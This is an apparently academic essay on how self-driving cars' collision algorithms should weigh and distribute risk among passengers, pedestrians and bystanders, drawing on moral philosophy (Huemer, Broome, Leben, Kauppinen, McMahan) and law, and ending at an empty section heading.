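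Gerdes and Thornton propose a ranking to decide which constraint should give way. A car should avoid hitting pedestrians and cyclists above all, then other vehicles, and then other objects. They accept that this may sometimes give a worse result overall, as when the car causes a great deal of property damage to spare a pedestrian a minor injury. They think society might accept this if it meant having cars that clearly put human life first. Kauppinen reaches a similar conclusion about the cyclist's arm with a different argument.

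The ranking of constraints by type of road user is implemented with different costs for breaking different constraints, so large weights return when the rules conflict. If the car can't avoid everyone, it has to compare the violations. The ranking doesn't help it choose between hitting one cyclist and hitting two, and if it adds up the costs, it is again aggregating harms across people.

Some engineers avoid these large penalties by keeping the levels separate. A rulebook is a ranked set of rules, each with a score for how badly a trajectory breaks it. The car compares trajectories by their scores on the most important rule and uses the next rule only if those scores are equal. A lexicographic controller does the same with objectives such as safety and speed, and Shakerinava and colleagues cite one designed for city driving.

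Exact ties are rare when the scores are continuous, so some controllers allow a margin. In a 2015 method by Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib, each objective can fall short of its best value by an acceptable amount to leave room for the next. A margin can lead a car to take more risk when it loses an option it wasn't going to use. Suppose three trajectories have total risks of 0.30, 0.28 and 0.26, and the riskier ones are quicker. With a margin of 0.03, the controller keeps the last two and chooses 0.28, the quicker one. If the safest trajectory becomes unavailable, the controller keeps the other two and chooses 0.30.

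### Strict priority on an ordinary journey

Every journey carries some risk of killing someone. If a car gave strict priority to minimising that risk, it would stay parked, since no saving in travel time could justify even a one-in-a-billion chance of a death. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* mentions a similar difficulty, the freezing robot problem, in which a machine that is allowed no residual risk can't move.

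Applying the priority only once the car is on the road would hardly help. Driving slightly more slowly nearly always lowers the risk a little, so the car would crawl. Comfort and travel time would matter only when two trajectories had exactly the same risk, which would be rare.

The same problem affects absolute moral rules. *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (Smith and Jackson 2006) discusses a skier who is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. Shooting the skier is the only way to save them. The absolutist view it considers permits shooting if the skier means to kill the ten, but forbids it, whatever the consequences, if the skier is innocent. The person with the gun doesn't know whether the skier is innocent.

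Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, considers three ways to apply an absolute rule when an action might break it. If any chance of a violation were enough to forbid an action, nearly everything would be forbidden. For example, someone with an absolute duty to keep promises could never rule out having made one and forgotten it. If the rule applied only when a violation was certain, it would almost never apply, because almost nothing is certain. The third option is to forbid an action, whatever its benefits, if the chance of a violation is above some threshold. Below that threshold, large enough benefits can justify the action.

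Engineers already use thresholds like this, such as the Munich planner's maximum acceptable risk, although the planner exceeds that limit when no trajectory satisfies it. Tarsney, in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, describes the obvious worry that such thresholds seem arbitrary, because an action with a 27 per cent chance of breaking a promise could be completely acceptable while one with a 28 per cent chance is strictly forbidden.

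Tarsney derives a threshold, instead of picking one arbitrarily, from the principle that nobody should choose an option if an alternative is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some. In his simplest case, someone must choose between going to a big game and helping a friend paint her house, which they may have promised to do. The principle requires them to help once the chance that they promised reaches 50 per cent. This threshold would be a poor safety limit for a car, because on its own it wouldn't exclude a manoeuvre with a 40 per cent chance of killing someone.

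### Risks that add up past the limit

Smith and Jackson also argue that permissible risks can combine into a forbidden one. Suppose the limit is a 5 per cent chance of killing an innocent person. Two skiers each threaten a different group, and each has a 4 per cent chance of being innocent. Shooting either one is within the limit, but the chance that at least one of them is innocent is 7.84 per cent, so shooting both is forbidden. Huemer thinks this violates the plausible principle that if each of two acts is right whether or not you do the other, then it is right to do both.

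A defender could apply the limit to the whole series of actions. Huemer replies with the example of criminal trials. Suppose the limit is a 10 per cent chance of ever punishing an innocent person, and courts convict only when the chance of innocence is below one in 10,000. If each conviction carries a risk just under that, the courts reach their limit after about 1,050 convictions and can then convict almost no one. If each juror counted only the trials they had sat on, two people on the same jury could need different amounts of evidence to convict.

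The same problem would arise with cars. Suppose a cyclist's risk of death from passing cars must stay below 1 in 10,000 a year, and each pass carries a risk of one in ten million. About 1,000 passes would reach that limit, which might take three weeks in a city. The next car would have to stay behind her, even though it would have passed as carefully as the others. It also has no way to detect how many cars have already passed her. If each car counted only its own passes, it would give extra room to cyclists it had passed before, and the total risk to each cyclist would still have no limit.

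Huemer shows that applying the limit to the risk that an action imposes on each individual can favour a much worse action. With a limit of 10 per cent, a soldier may not shoot one person who has a 10.1 per cent chance of being an innocent civilian. But he may have a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million innocent people, because each person faced only a 10 per cent risk. A car with the same limit could not swerve towards one person with a 10.1 per cent chance of dying, but it could swerve towards 20 people with a 9 per cent chance each.

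Another proposal is to ignore very small chances. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, notes that this would let absolutist theories give guidance under risk. The rule would be dangerous for a fleet, though. If each car ignored chances below one in a million, it would ignore a one-in-ten-million risk of hurting a cyclist by passing too closely, and many people would be hurt if the fleet made such passes often enough.

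Restricting the absolute rule to intended harm would allow people to drive, since hardly any driver intends to kill a cyclist. Huemer points out that the uncertainty returns when someone intends to harm a person who may or may not be innocent. The restricted rule would also almost never apply to cars, so it would not limit how closely a car may pass a cyclist to save time.

Huemer prefers to give up infinite priority. If a violation that is certain to occur counts against an action with a large but finite weight W, a violation with probability p counts with weight p × W. The weight then changes gradually with the risk, and rights still prevail in all but extreme cases. He doubts that there is any good evidence for preferring an absolute rule to this moderate view.

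For a car, this means going back to a weighted sum and choosing how many minor injuries should count as much as a death. In the example of the emergency stops, the Department of Transportation's scale sets the number at about 333. If a designer raised it to 10,000, the car would brake whenever braking lowered a pedestrian's risk of death by more than one in a million. More pedestrians would survive, but the car would stop suddenly far more often, and each stop would still have a 1 per cent chance of hurting the passenger.

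## Can weights spread risk fairly?

A weighted sum can distribute risk in ways that seem unfair, even when every injury is equally severe. Suppose a car can steer left, steer right or go straight, and the only people in danger are Ana, its passenger, and Ben, a pedestrian.

| Manoeuvre | Ana's risk | Ben's risk | Weighted cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steer left | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 × w |
| Steer right | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 × (1 − w) |
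| Go straight | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.22 |

Only the ratio between the weights matters, so we can make them add up to 1, with w for Ana and 1 − w for Ben. The weighted total for going straight is then always 0.22. If w is 0.5 or less, the total for steering left is at most 0.20. If w is more than 0.5, the total for steering right is below 0.20, so no pair of weights makes the car go straight.

Many people would consider going straight the fairest choice, because neither person bears all the risk. It is also efficient, meaning no alternative is better for one person without being worse for the other. All three manoeuvres are efficient, but weights can select only two of them.

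A graph with Ana's risk on one axis and Ben's on the other shows why. All points with the same weighted sum of the two risks lie on a straight line, and the weights set its slope. The option with the lowest sum is the last one this line touches as it slides towards zero risk. The point for going straight is slightly farther from zero risk than the line joining the other two points, so one of those two is always last. If going straight gave each person a 19 per cent risk instead of 22, any w between 0.475 and 0.525 would select it.

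In 1997 Indraneel Das and John Dennis described this limit for engineers who vary the weights hoping to find every efficient design. They also showed that evenly spaced weights don't generally produce evenly spaced designs. The car is an extreme case, because raising w from 0.49 to 0.51 moves all the risk from Ana to Ben.

A defender of weighted sums could reply that the compromise hurts more people. Over 1,000 cases like this one, going straight would injure about 440 people, while swerving either way would injure about 400. But if w were 0.51 in every car, all 400 would be pedestrians. Such a slight preference for passengers hardly seems to justify putting every injury on pedestrians.

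Researchers who train machines to pursue several goals at once face the same limit when they add the goals up. One way around it is to let the machine choose at random. If the car tossed a fair coin to choose between left and right, Ana and Ben would each face a 20 per cent risk, which is lower than either would face if the car went straight.

### Tossing a coin

However, tossing the coin never has a lower weighted sum of harm than both swerves. The coin's expected weighted harm is the average of the two swerves' weighted harms, so it can't be lower than both. With a party weight of 1 for each person, steering left, steering right and tossing the coin all have an expected weighted harm of 0.40. If the weights differ at all, one of the swerves has a lower weighted harm than the coin.

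The economist Peter Diamond raised this problem in 1967 as an objection to Harsanyi's argument for weighted sums. The usual example is a single kidney that two patients need equally. The intuition behind the objection, as Bradley and Stefánsson describe it, is that whenever two people have an equal claim to something indivisible, an impartial planner would rather hold a lottery than give it to one of them outright.

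Diamond accepted expected utility theory for each person's own choices but not for society's. Suppose that putting Ana at risk and putting Ben at risk are equally bad. If each option is then given a 50 per cent chance of being replaced by putting Ana at risk, the first still puts Ana at risk for certain, while the second becomes a fair coin flip between Ana and Ben. The theory implies that these two new options are also equally bad. Anyone who thinks the coin flip is better has to reject that inference, which Harsanyi's theorem depends on.

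Harsanyi replied in 1975 that moral decisions are not exempt from the ordinary standards of rational choice. His defenders can explain the appeal of lotteries by pointing to their side effects. A coin toss stops programmers from quietly favouring people like themselves, and it helps assure the loser that nobody chose against them. These are good reasons to toss a coin, but they would disappear if everyone knew that the software was unbiased, and many people would still want the coin toss in that case.

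Tossing coins also creates a practical problem because the Munich planner plans a new trajectory after every time step. If it rated tossing a coin above choosing outright, it would do so again at the next step and toss again, and the car might weave between Ana and Ben. In 1989 the economist Mark Machina discussed a parent who tosses a coin to decide which of two children gets a treat. The child who loses asks for another toss, and the parent can answer that the child has already had a chance. A car could similarly store the first result and follow it, but its choice would then depend on the earlier toss as well as on the risks ahead.

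John Broome, a philosopher and economist, has an account of fairness under which a sum of harms can favor tossing the coin. According to *Treating Broome Fairly*, he thinks fairness is about people's claims to a good and requires treating equal claims equally. When people can't share the good, equal chances are a partial substitute. In his 1991 book *Weighing Goods*, Broome treated unfairness as a harm to the person who suffers it. Being hit after a fair toss is then a different outcome from being hit because the software picked you. If the unfairness of being picked adds f to the total harm, the total is 0.40 + f for steering left and still 0.40 for the coin toss, so the car tosses the coin.

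The size of f matters when the options are unequal. Broome (1998), in *Kamm on fairness*, argues that tossing a coin is the only fair way to choose between saving five people and saving one, but that we should save the five anyway because the greater good outweighs the unfairness. One person dies if we save the five, compared with an average of three if we toss a coin. If we add unfairness and deaths together, his verdict implies that the unfairness to the one person counts for less than two deaths.

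This keeps the party weights fixed, but designers could not get a value for f from crash records. The repair is also too easy if they can add a new harm whenever they dislike the result. They would have to choose f in advance and accept its results in other cases, as Broome does when he saves the five.

### Making two people worse off

The equality term in the Munich planner is a more direct fix. For two people, it is the difference between their risks. The worst possible injury is the same in each option below, so the planner's term for the greatest possible harm doesn't affect the ranking.

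| Ana's risk | Ben's risk | Average risk | Difference | Sum with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0 | 0.22 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |

The planner now finds the compromise it missed with fixed weights. But if an obstacle rules out the compromise, it picks the last option over the first, even though the last is worse for both Ana and Ben.

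Rewriting the sum shows what has gone wrong. For two people and equal weights, it equals

1.5 × the higher risk − 0.5 × the lower risk

The minus sign means putting the safer person in more danger lowers the cost. This happens whenever the weight on equality is more than half the weight on average risk, however many people are involved. The Munich team weighted the two equally in its simulations, which puts the weight on equality well above that limit.

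The same flaw explains why adding the equality term in the three-manoeuvre example made the car swerve towards the third party instead of into the barrier. From highest to lowest, the three people's risks were 20, 2 and 0 per cent if the car hit the barrier, and 20, 2 and 2 per cent if it swerved towards the third party. The only difference is that the safest person is in more danger in the second case. The people are ranked differently in the two cases, so swerving towards the third party isn't worse for everyone, but someone who didn't care who faced which risk would have no reason to prefer it.

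The team guarded against a similar problem elsewhere in the formula. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* explains that the discount for people responsible for a danger uses the same weight as average risk, so that the planner never increases their risk without any benefit. The equality term has no such safeguard. A maximum acceptable risk between 40 and 50 per cent could exclude the worse option, but if both options exceeded the limit, the planner would still choose the 50 per cent risks.

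Derek Parfit named this problem the levelling-down objection. If inequality is bad in itself, then a disaster that makes the fortunate as badly off as everyone else is an improvement in one respect, even though it helps nobody. Parfit thought many people would find this hard to accept. Larry Temkin, who defends equality, replied that a change can be better in one respect and still be worse overall, so an egalitarian can value equality and still oppose blinding sighted people to make them equal to the blind.

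Temkin's reply suggests how to set the weight. If equality gets 0.4 times the weight of average risk, the three options score 0.36, 0.22 and 0.50, where lower is better, so the car chooses the compromise when it is available and never makes both people worse off. Any weight between 0.05 and 0.5 would work in this example. Parfit's objection still applies to the reasoning, because the difference term counts an increase in Ben's danger as an improvement, but the average term now outweighs it.

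A designer can avoid even that by making the penalty for each person's risk grow faster than the risk itself, much as the prioritarian curve did for welfare. Squaring the risks and adding them gives 0.16 for steering left or right, 0.097 for going straight and 0.50 for the option that is worse for both. Increasing anyone's risk can never lower this sum. *From Utilitarian to Rawlsian Designs for Algorithmic Fairness* (2023) develops a family of machine learning objectives that lie between minimising total harm and protecting the worst-off. The designer chooses a degree of risk aversion instead of fixing a weight for each group in advance.

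Squaring each person's risk, however, ranks a 1 per cent risk to each of 100 people as better than a 20 per cent risk to one person, although the first injures five times as many people on average. It also gives almost no weight to the small risks of ordinary driving, since the square of one in 100,000 is one in ten billion. Unless the designer rescales the result, comfort and travel time will outweigh these risks.

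### Leben's algorithm

John Rawls allowed inequalities if they worked to everyone's advantage. *Automated Driving Without Ethics* (2023) applies this to road safety, proposing that each road user should have as much safety as is compatible with others' safety, and that any differences should benefit those most at risk. This principle wouldn't justify raising Ana's risk from 40 to 50 per cent to match Ben's.

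In 2017, the philosopher Derek Leben proposed a collision algorithm based on Rawls's ideas. Rawls imagined people choosing principles behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing their own position in society. In Leben's version, as *Society-in-the-Loop* (2017) describes it, people don't know whether they are passengers or pedestrians in the accident. Leben thinks they would choose maximin, the rule that makes the worst outcome for anyone as good as possible.

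*How to Build a Rawlsian Algorithm for Self-Driving Cars* (2017) describes an algorithm that finds the lowest chance of survival anyone would have under each action, then picks the action for which this number is highest. If actions tie, it removes the tied values and compares the next lowest ones. If the actions still tie, it chooses at random. With Ana and Ben, an algorithm like this would make the car go straight, because the highest risk to either of them would then be 22 per cent instead of 40.

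Leben's algorithm is less attractive in that article's example. A car with one passenger can brake and hit four pedestrians, leaving each a 5 per cent chance of survival, or swerve into a wall, leaving the passenger a 1 per cent chance. Anyone the car doesn't endanger has a 99 per cent chance. The algorithm brakes because the lowest chance of survival is then 5 per cent rather than 1 per cent. On average, about 3.8 people die if the car brakes, compared with about 1.0 if it swerves. If the 5 and 1 per cent figures were swapped, the car would swerve, so an error of a few percentage points in the crash data could change who dies.

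A weighted sum would favor braking in this case only if harm to the passenger had a weight above about 3.8. With eight pedestrians the weight would have to be above 7.7, and it keeps rising with the size of the group. Maximin gives the same answer for any number of pedestrians.

Leben accepts that the result is counterintuitive, but he points out that any moral rule will have some counterintuitive results if a machine follows it consistently. In *Ethics for Robots*, he also argues that engineers should work on the problem of cooperation between self-interested individuals, which he thinks human moral psychology evolved to solve, rather than try to imitate that psychology.

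Self-interested people probably would not agree to this algorithm, though. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the five would have a 76 per cent chance of dying if the car braked and a 21 per cent chance if it swerved. Harsanyi criticised Rawls's use of maximin on similar grounds. His example was a New Yorker with a dull job offer at home and a much better one in Chicago. Under maximin, she would have to take the dull job, because the flight to Chicago might crash.

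Geoff Keeling rejects Leben's proposal in *Against Leben's Rawlsian Collision Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2017). His argument uses the Archimedean property, a principle of expected utility theory. If A is better than B, then A combined with a small enough chance of some terrible outcome C is still better than B. Anyone who crosses a road to buy lunch accepts something like this principle, but it is incompatible with judging every gamble by its worst outcome.

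Leben might answer that his algorithm compares chances of survival and doesn't treat every possible death as certain. Keeling questions that step too. Rawls's principles distribute primary goods, which are things anyone would want whatever their plans. Survival is clearly one, but it isn't obvious that a probability of survival is. The people behind Leben's veil are choosing between gambles on survival, so they need a reason to ignore how likely they are to be in each position. Rawls would say that they have no basis for estimating those odds. That claim seems strained here, because the algorithm already uses crash statistics to estimate everyone's chance of survival.

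How the algorithm breaks ties also matters. Suppose the passenger and the four pedestrians would each have a 5 per cent chance of surviving if hit. If the algorithm removes every 5 per cent figure, only 99 per cent figures remain on both sides, so the car tosses a coin between hitting one person and hitting four. Economists usually remove one tied figure from each side at a time. The next comparison is then 5 per cent for braking against 99 per cent for swerving, so the car swerves. Keeling notes that this method, called leximin, favours saving the greater number when the survival chances are fully known.

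### Combining principles without a method

The Munich team combined several principles because it thought no single one was enough to distribute risk fairly. According to Suryana and colleagues, Kirchmair and Paulo's reply, *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms* (2023), criticised the planner for not being transparent about how it resolves conflicts between these principles. The reply cites a bioethics textbook by Bernard Gert, Charles Culver and Danner Clouser, who had long made a similar complaint about medical ethics. They argued that a list of principles with no theory connecting them doesn't help a doctor decide what to do when two of them conflict.

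Ana and Ben's case supports the objection. Reducing average risk and treating people equally are both reasonable aims, but giving them equal weight can make everyone involved worse off, even though it sounds neutral. The Munich team leaves the weights to public agreement, yet people could easily agree to equal weights without realising that this gives the safest person's risk a negative weight. They would need to see the choices that the weights produce.

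In their 2025 book *Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, Paulo and Kirchmair argue that a policy has more support the better it fits both public preferences and established moral theories. Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, replies that they leave the balance between the two largely unspecified, so their method of combining them risks being "additive rather than integrative". That description would also fit the Munich planner, which combines its principles in a weighted sum.

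Hölzer also questions a survey result that they cite to show that the public wants cars to save the larger group. They report that when participants could choose equal treatment, 17.9 per cent did so and 81.6 per cent still preferred to save more lives. Hölzer thinks they have reversed the two figures. If he is right, most participants chose equal treatment, and a car that simply minimised deaths would go against their preference.

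## What is owed to people one has put at risk?

Equal risks seem fair when nothing distinguishes the people who face them, but less fair when one of those people created the danger. Suppose Ana's car goes out of control while Ben is sitting on a park bench, and the car can steer into Ben or into a ditch. Even if Ana has driven carefully, many people would say that she should bear more of the risk, because she chose to drive and Ben did nothing that could endanger anyone.

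One defense of this view is that Ana is morally liable to the harm, meaning that through her own conduct she has lost the right not to suffer it. She can be liable without deserving the harm or being to blame for anything. Unlike deserving harm, being liable to it is no reason to hurt someone when everyone could escape safely.

### The careful driver

In *The Basis of Moral Liability to Defensive Killing*, McMahan (2005) imagines a driver who maintains his car well and always pays attention to the road. A freak event sends the car out of control towards a pedestrian, who will die unless she blows up the car with an explosive device she happens to be carrying. McMahan thinks the driver, although not at fault, is morally liable to be killed because he chose to drive for his own purposes, knowing there was a tiny chance he would lose control of the car.

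The pedestrian also made a choice, since she could have stayed at home. McMahan accepts this but thinks the driver's choice is different because driving is a type of activity that people know to be dangerous to others. He contrasts the driver with a man who is about to press "send" on his phone, unaware that a villain has connected the button to a bomb. That man also threatens someone through a voluntary act, but he has no reason to think a phone call could kill anyone, so he isn't liable.

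McMahan admits that the difference between the driver and the pedestrian is "comparatively slight". That difference is enough to decide the case because one of them has to bear all the harm. If the pedestrian could save herself by injuring the driver and accepting a minor injury of her own, she might have to do that instead of killing him.

The philosopher Jonathan Quong denies that the careful driver is liable at all. On his account, people become liable only by treating others as if they lacked a right that they in fact have. For example, a frightened householder might mistake a harmless stranger for the stranger's twin brother, an escaped murderer, and attack him. The householder acts as though the stranger had lost his right not to be attacked, but a careful driver doesn't assume that pedestrians have lost any such right. Quong thinks careful driving is a permissible practice, partly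 because its risks don't fall disproportionately on some groups.

That condition matters for automated cars. If a whole fleet steered danger away from passengers and towards pedestrians, its risks might well fall disproportionately on one group. Someone who agrees with Quong about careful human drivers could therefore still object to a high party weight for passengers.

Quong also warns against confusing liability with what is permissible all things considered. The pedestrian may be allowed to save herself even if the driver has kept all his rights, because it would be too much to ask her to give up her life. An engineer programming a car can't give that reason, because the engineer's life isn't at stake. The dispute over liability therefore matters more to the engineer than to the pedestrian.

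### Reckless runners and lost runners

Kauppinen extends the idea of liability from self-defence to accidents. In one of his cases, three students racing home from a party jump over a wall in front of a truck. Ricky, the driver, can't brake in time, so she can either carry on towards the students or steer onto the footpath, where Sven is walking back to work. Kauppinen thinks she must not steer towards Sven, even though doing so would endanger fewer people. The students' choice is the reason someone has to bear the risk, though they don't deserve to be hit.

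For Kauppinen, people are at least minimally responsible for a risky situation if they meet three conditions:

- They were in a position to know that their action created a non-negligible risk of such a situation.
- They could have done something else without unreasonable cost to themselves or others.
- They acted voluntarily.

Someone who meets all three is liable, provided the risk can be shifted to them. Kauppinen adds that, unless other moral considerations override this duty, anyone who can must shift risk from people who aren't liable to people who are, and must not shift it the other way.

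In a second case, three runners in the Stockholm marathon take a wrong turn because of misleading signs and jump over a barrier in front of a car. They had good reason to believe the route was closed to traffic, so they do not meet the first condition. Nobody is liable, and the driver should steer towards the one man on the pavement because this endangers fewer people. The students in the first case would not meet the second condition if they had been running from a terrorist attack.

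The duty can also favour one person over two. If two people push a third into the road, Kauppinen thinks the driver should steer towards the pushers if possible.

Kauppinen defends these verdicts partly by distinguishing two kinds of bad luck. The students took a gamble and lost, but Sven did nothing that he could reasonably expect to be dangerous. He also draws on Scanlon's idea that people have a weaker complaint about a harm if they had a real opportunity to avoid it.

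The students' case is less helpful for judging careful people, however, because the students were careless as well as responsible for the danger. Their carelessness might be the only reason it seems right for them to bear the risk, so someone could agree with Kauppinen about the students and still side with Quong about the careful driver.

### Why the user comes second

Kauppinen then considers Jerry, who keeps his self-driving car well maintained and updated. A freak event sends it off the road towards Janey, who is sunbathing in a park. The car can hit Janey or drive into a ravine with Jerry inside, and each option carries a high risk of death. The argument for choosing the ravine runs as follows:

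1. Even a careful user is at least minimally responsible for choosing an activity that may put innocent people in serious danger, assuming there was a reasonable alternative.
2. This responsibility makes the user liable to harm, though only to a low degree.
3. Someone sunbathing in a park isn't liable to harm from traffic.
4. If a risk must fall on one of two people and only one is liable, a neutral decision-maker must direct it towards that person, unless something such as a special obligation overrides this.
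5. The programmer is, and should be, neutral between the user and the sunbather.
6. The programmer must therefore make the car direct the risk, or a larger share of it, towards the user by default.

This conclusion might not apply to a human driver. Kauppinen leaves open whether the driver may let her car hit the sunbather, under the kind of permission to favour oneself that Scheffler defended. The programmer has no such permission, and Kauppinen thinks users shouldn't be able to choose a setting that guarantees their own survival either. A user whose car is programmed to steer into a ravine in a rare emergency accepts only a minute chance of dying, whereas a driver who steers into one accepts almost certain death.

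The default for users is also easier to program than the duty to treat reckless runners differently from lost ones, because software can detect that someone is riding in the car but can't easily determine why a runner is in the road.

Because Jerry's liability is low, Kauppinen would prefer him to share the burden with Janey. The car could do this by choosing at random, perhaps with a four-in-five chance of endangering Jerry and a one-in-five chance of endangering Janey.

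The argument is less convincing when the car carries four adults. Each of them is liable only to a low degree, yet Kauppinen's duty normally takes priority over minimising harm. The duty therefore seems to require the car to risk four lives to spare one, unless the difference in numbers is large enough to override it. This requirement is hard to justify by a difference between the adults and the person spared that McMahan calls slight.

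### Risks that go one way

In 1972 the legal scholar George Fletcher argued that the law should compensate people for harm from risks that are greater than, and different in kind from, those they impose in return. Two planes flying close together put each other at similar risk, but a plane flying over a house endangers the people inside, who pose no risk to the plane.

Drivers and pedestrians are more like the plane and the house. The severity scale already reflects how much worse a collision is for the pedestrian. But Fletcher's point would still apply if a manoeuvre exposed the passenger and the pedestrian to equal chances of the same injury, because only the passenger is travelling in something that can easily kill the other person.

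Berkey makes a similar suggestion in *Autonomous Vehicles, Business Ethics, and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic*. He would spread the risks of the road as evenly as possible while minimising total harm, unless there is a compelling moral reason to do otherwise. He thinks people who ride in vehicles should bear a greater share where possible, because pedestrians expose nobody to risk just by using the road and cyclists expose others to fairly small risks. It may then be wrong for a car to swerve into one pedestrian even if this is the only way to protect several occupants from very serious harm. Berkey finds this conclusion plausible but doesn't defend it in detail.

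Berkey is more cautious about comparing one vehicle with another. If automated cars are safer than ordinary ones, their users might claim extra protection for exposing others to less risk. Berkey would accept some priority for these users if everyone had equal access to the safer cars. But he expects the early cars to go mostly to wealthier people, and he rejects a scheme that would penalise drivers who can't afford to switch.

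A driver could reply that pedestrians benefit from traffic too. They receive deliveries, they may need an ambulance, and most of them ride in cars at other times. Two neighbours who drive equally often may impose about the same risk on each other over a year, even if one happens to be walking when the other's car fails.

This weakens Fletcher's argument as applied to people who drive as much as everyone else, but not to people who rarely or never ride in a car. Benefiting from traffic also differs from creating a particular danger. Someone who receives parcels may have a reason to help pay for roads, but that doesn't mean they should be hit to protect a stranger on the way to lunch.

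### Duties in law

Under American accident law, people can owe something to those they have endangered even if they were not at fault. Section 39 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of the law, covers conduct that creates a continuing risk of physical harm, "even though not tortious". The person responsible must use reasonable care to prevent or minimise the harm if it is of a type characteristic of the conduct.

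In a 2025 review for Jotwell, an online law journal, Nora Freeman Engstrom gives the example of a driver whose car stalls through no fault of their own. The driver must still take reasonable steps to reduce the danger to other motorists. She also describes a man who lends his car to a neighbour, believing it is in good repair, and later learns that the brakes are faulty. He can be liable if he doesn't warn the neighbour. But someone who takes a friend to a basketball game has no duty under this section if the friend falls down the stairs, because falling isn't a characteristic risk of taking someone to a game.

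On one view, the duty to help people one has put at risk is an exception to the general American rule that people have no duty to rescue strangers. *There's No Such Thing as Affirmative Duty* (Abraham and Kendrick, 2019) instead treats duties that follow from earlier risky conduct as ordinary negligence. On either view, the person who created the danger owes the people at risk more than a passer-by does.

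However, reasonable care doesn't require people to take the injury themselves. In some road conditions, the stranded driver may reasonably do nothing. Courts also rarely rely on the rule. According to Jotwell's review, 32 American jurisdictions have adopted it, but only courts in Texas and West Virginia cite it often.

Tort law gives only partial support to the idea that people who create danger should bear it. McMahan acknowledges that the law wouldn't make his careful driver pay if he merely injured the pedestrian. He thinks the law would be more just if it did, but accepts that lawmakers also have to consider the rule's consequences.

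Germany's ethics commission on automated driving took a firmer position in 2017. Its ninth rule forbids parties involved in creating mobility risks from sacrificing those who are not involved. It also forbids offsetting victims against one another, but allows general programming to reduce the number of injuries.

The ban on sacrificing uninvolved people is a constraint, so in the three-manoeuvre example a car that followed it could not swerve towards a third party on the pavement, whatever weight it gave the passenger. The ban is less helpful in choosing between braking and hitting the barrier. A pedestrian on a crossing is taking part in traffic but does little to create the risk, so it is unclear whether they count as involved. It is also unclear whether adding one chance in a million to a bystander's risk counts as sacrificing them.

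### Are users merely unlucky?

Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin (2014), in *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles*, object to singling out the person whose car crashes, because that person did the same as every other user and "was simply unlucky". They suggest that all users share the cost of accidents, perhaps through a tax or mandatory insurance.

Kauppinen replies that bad luck may excuse users from blame, but that he isn't blaming them. This is a good reply, but it leaves part of the objection unanswered. Millions of people take the same small risk of endangering someone, and one of them dies in the ravine. Insurance can spread only the financial cost among the others.

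However, programming every car the same way spreads the risk beforehand. Suppose a default against users would kill 20 of a country's 20 million users each year. Each user would accept an extra annual risk of one in a million, and nobody would know in advance who would die.

This fits well with the rest of Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin's argument. They think we should judge the introduction of automated cars by the risks people face when the decision is made, not by who eventually gets hurt. They also say that users take part in a practice that imposes risks and costs on others, and should bear that burden. Their point about luck is a good reason not to blame Jerry after a crash, but it doesn't seem to be a reason against programming his car to protect Janey.

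They do worry seriously about any group whose risk of injury would rise when automated cars arrive. A fleet that strongly favoured its passengers could raise that risk for pedestrians.

### Passengers who had little choice

Some passengers don't meet Kauppinen's conditions. For example, someone who needs dialysis and has no other way to reach the hospital would have to make an unreasonable sacrifice to stay at home. Kauppinen says that a driver with the only means of getting a heart attack victim to hospital in time would be fully excused, and probably not liable at all.

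It is hard to say where such excuses end. McMahan lists people driving an ambulance, taking a child to the doctor, taking a sick dog to the vet and going to present a philosophy paper. He sees no principled place to draw a line between those who are liable and those who aren't. A car may have the destination but no information about how much the trip matters or whether the passenger could have taken a bus.

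A passenger with a good excuse doesn't gain priority over the pedestrian. If neither is liable, the duty to shift risk doesn't apply, and the car should minimise serious harm.

Children are a harder case because a six-year-old in the back seat didn't choose the journey and couldn't have judged its risks. The child is therefore no more liable than Janey. Kauppinen avoids this problem by discussing a car with one user. Suppose instead that the car carries a parent and child. Driving into the ravine would kill both the parent, who is liable, and the child, who isn't. Hitting Janey would kill only her, and she isn't liable either. The parent's life still has value, so the car should apparently hit Janey, although it would have spared her if the parent had been alone.

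Berkey's argument has the same gap, because it concerns people who choose to ride. A designer could have the car detect children, but treating passengers differently by age seems to conflict with the European rule against weighting people's personal characteristics. A car that ignored age would sometimes treat a child as having chosen to endanger others.

### The company's part in the danger

The argument about Jerry also depends on the programmer being neutral. A company that runs driverless taxis isn't neutral, because it has agreed to carry its passengers safely. Kauppinen accepts that special obligations can override the duty to shift risk. For example, people might not have to shift a risk towards their own child, even if the child is liable to it.

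Selling someone a taxi ride doesn't create that kind of relationship. A carrier must take good care of its passengers, but that duty normally limits how it may treat them and doesn't entitle it to harm others for their benefit. A human taxi driver couldn't justify mounting the pavement and hitting someone by saying the passenger had paid for a safe ride.

The manufacturer may be more responsible for the danger than the passenger. It knows more about how the car can fail, it could have chosen a different design, and it puts many such cars on the road. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin note that a manufacturer probably knew, or should have known, about a flaw that tends to cause accidents. They would still limit the manufacturer's legal responsibility if full liability might stop companies from developing cars that save lives.

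However responsible the manufacturer is, either the passenger or the pedestrian will be injured. The manufacturer can pay compensation afterwards, but its responsibility matters to the choice between them only if it reduces the passenger's responsibility.

It probably does for some passengers. Kauppinen follows the philosopher Sven Nyholm in comparing users to managers, who share responsibility for what their workers do. The comparison suits Jerry, who owns and updates his car, better than someone who hails a taxi and knows nothing about its software. The taxi passenger still chose to travel by car, which is some reason to put more of the risk on them than on a pedestrian, but a weaker reason than in Jerry's case. A delivery vehicle with nobody on board has no passenger to protect, so it should hit the barrier.

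Berkey thinks no firm should be the first to sell automated cars that systematically favour their occupants. He thinks that once one firm has done so, others are probably permitted to follow. If he is right, one unscrupulous firm could be enough to weaken pedestrians' protection.

### Equal care, whoever caused the danger

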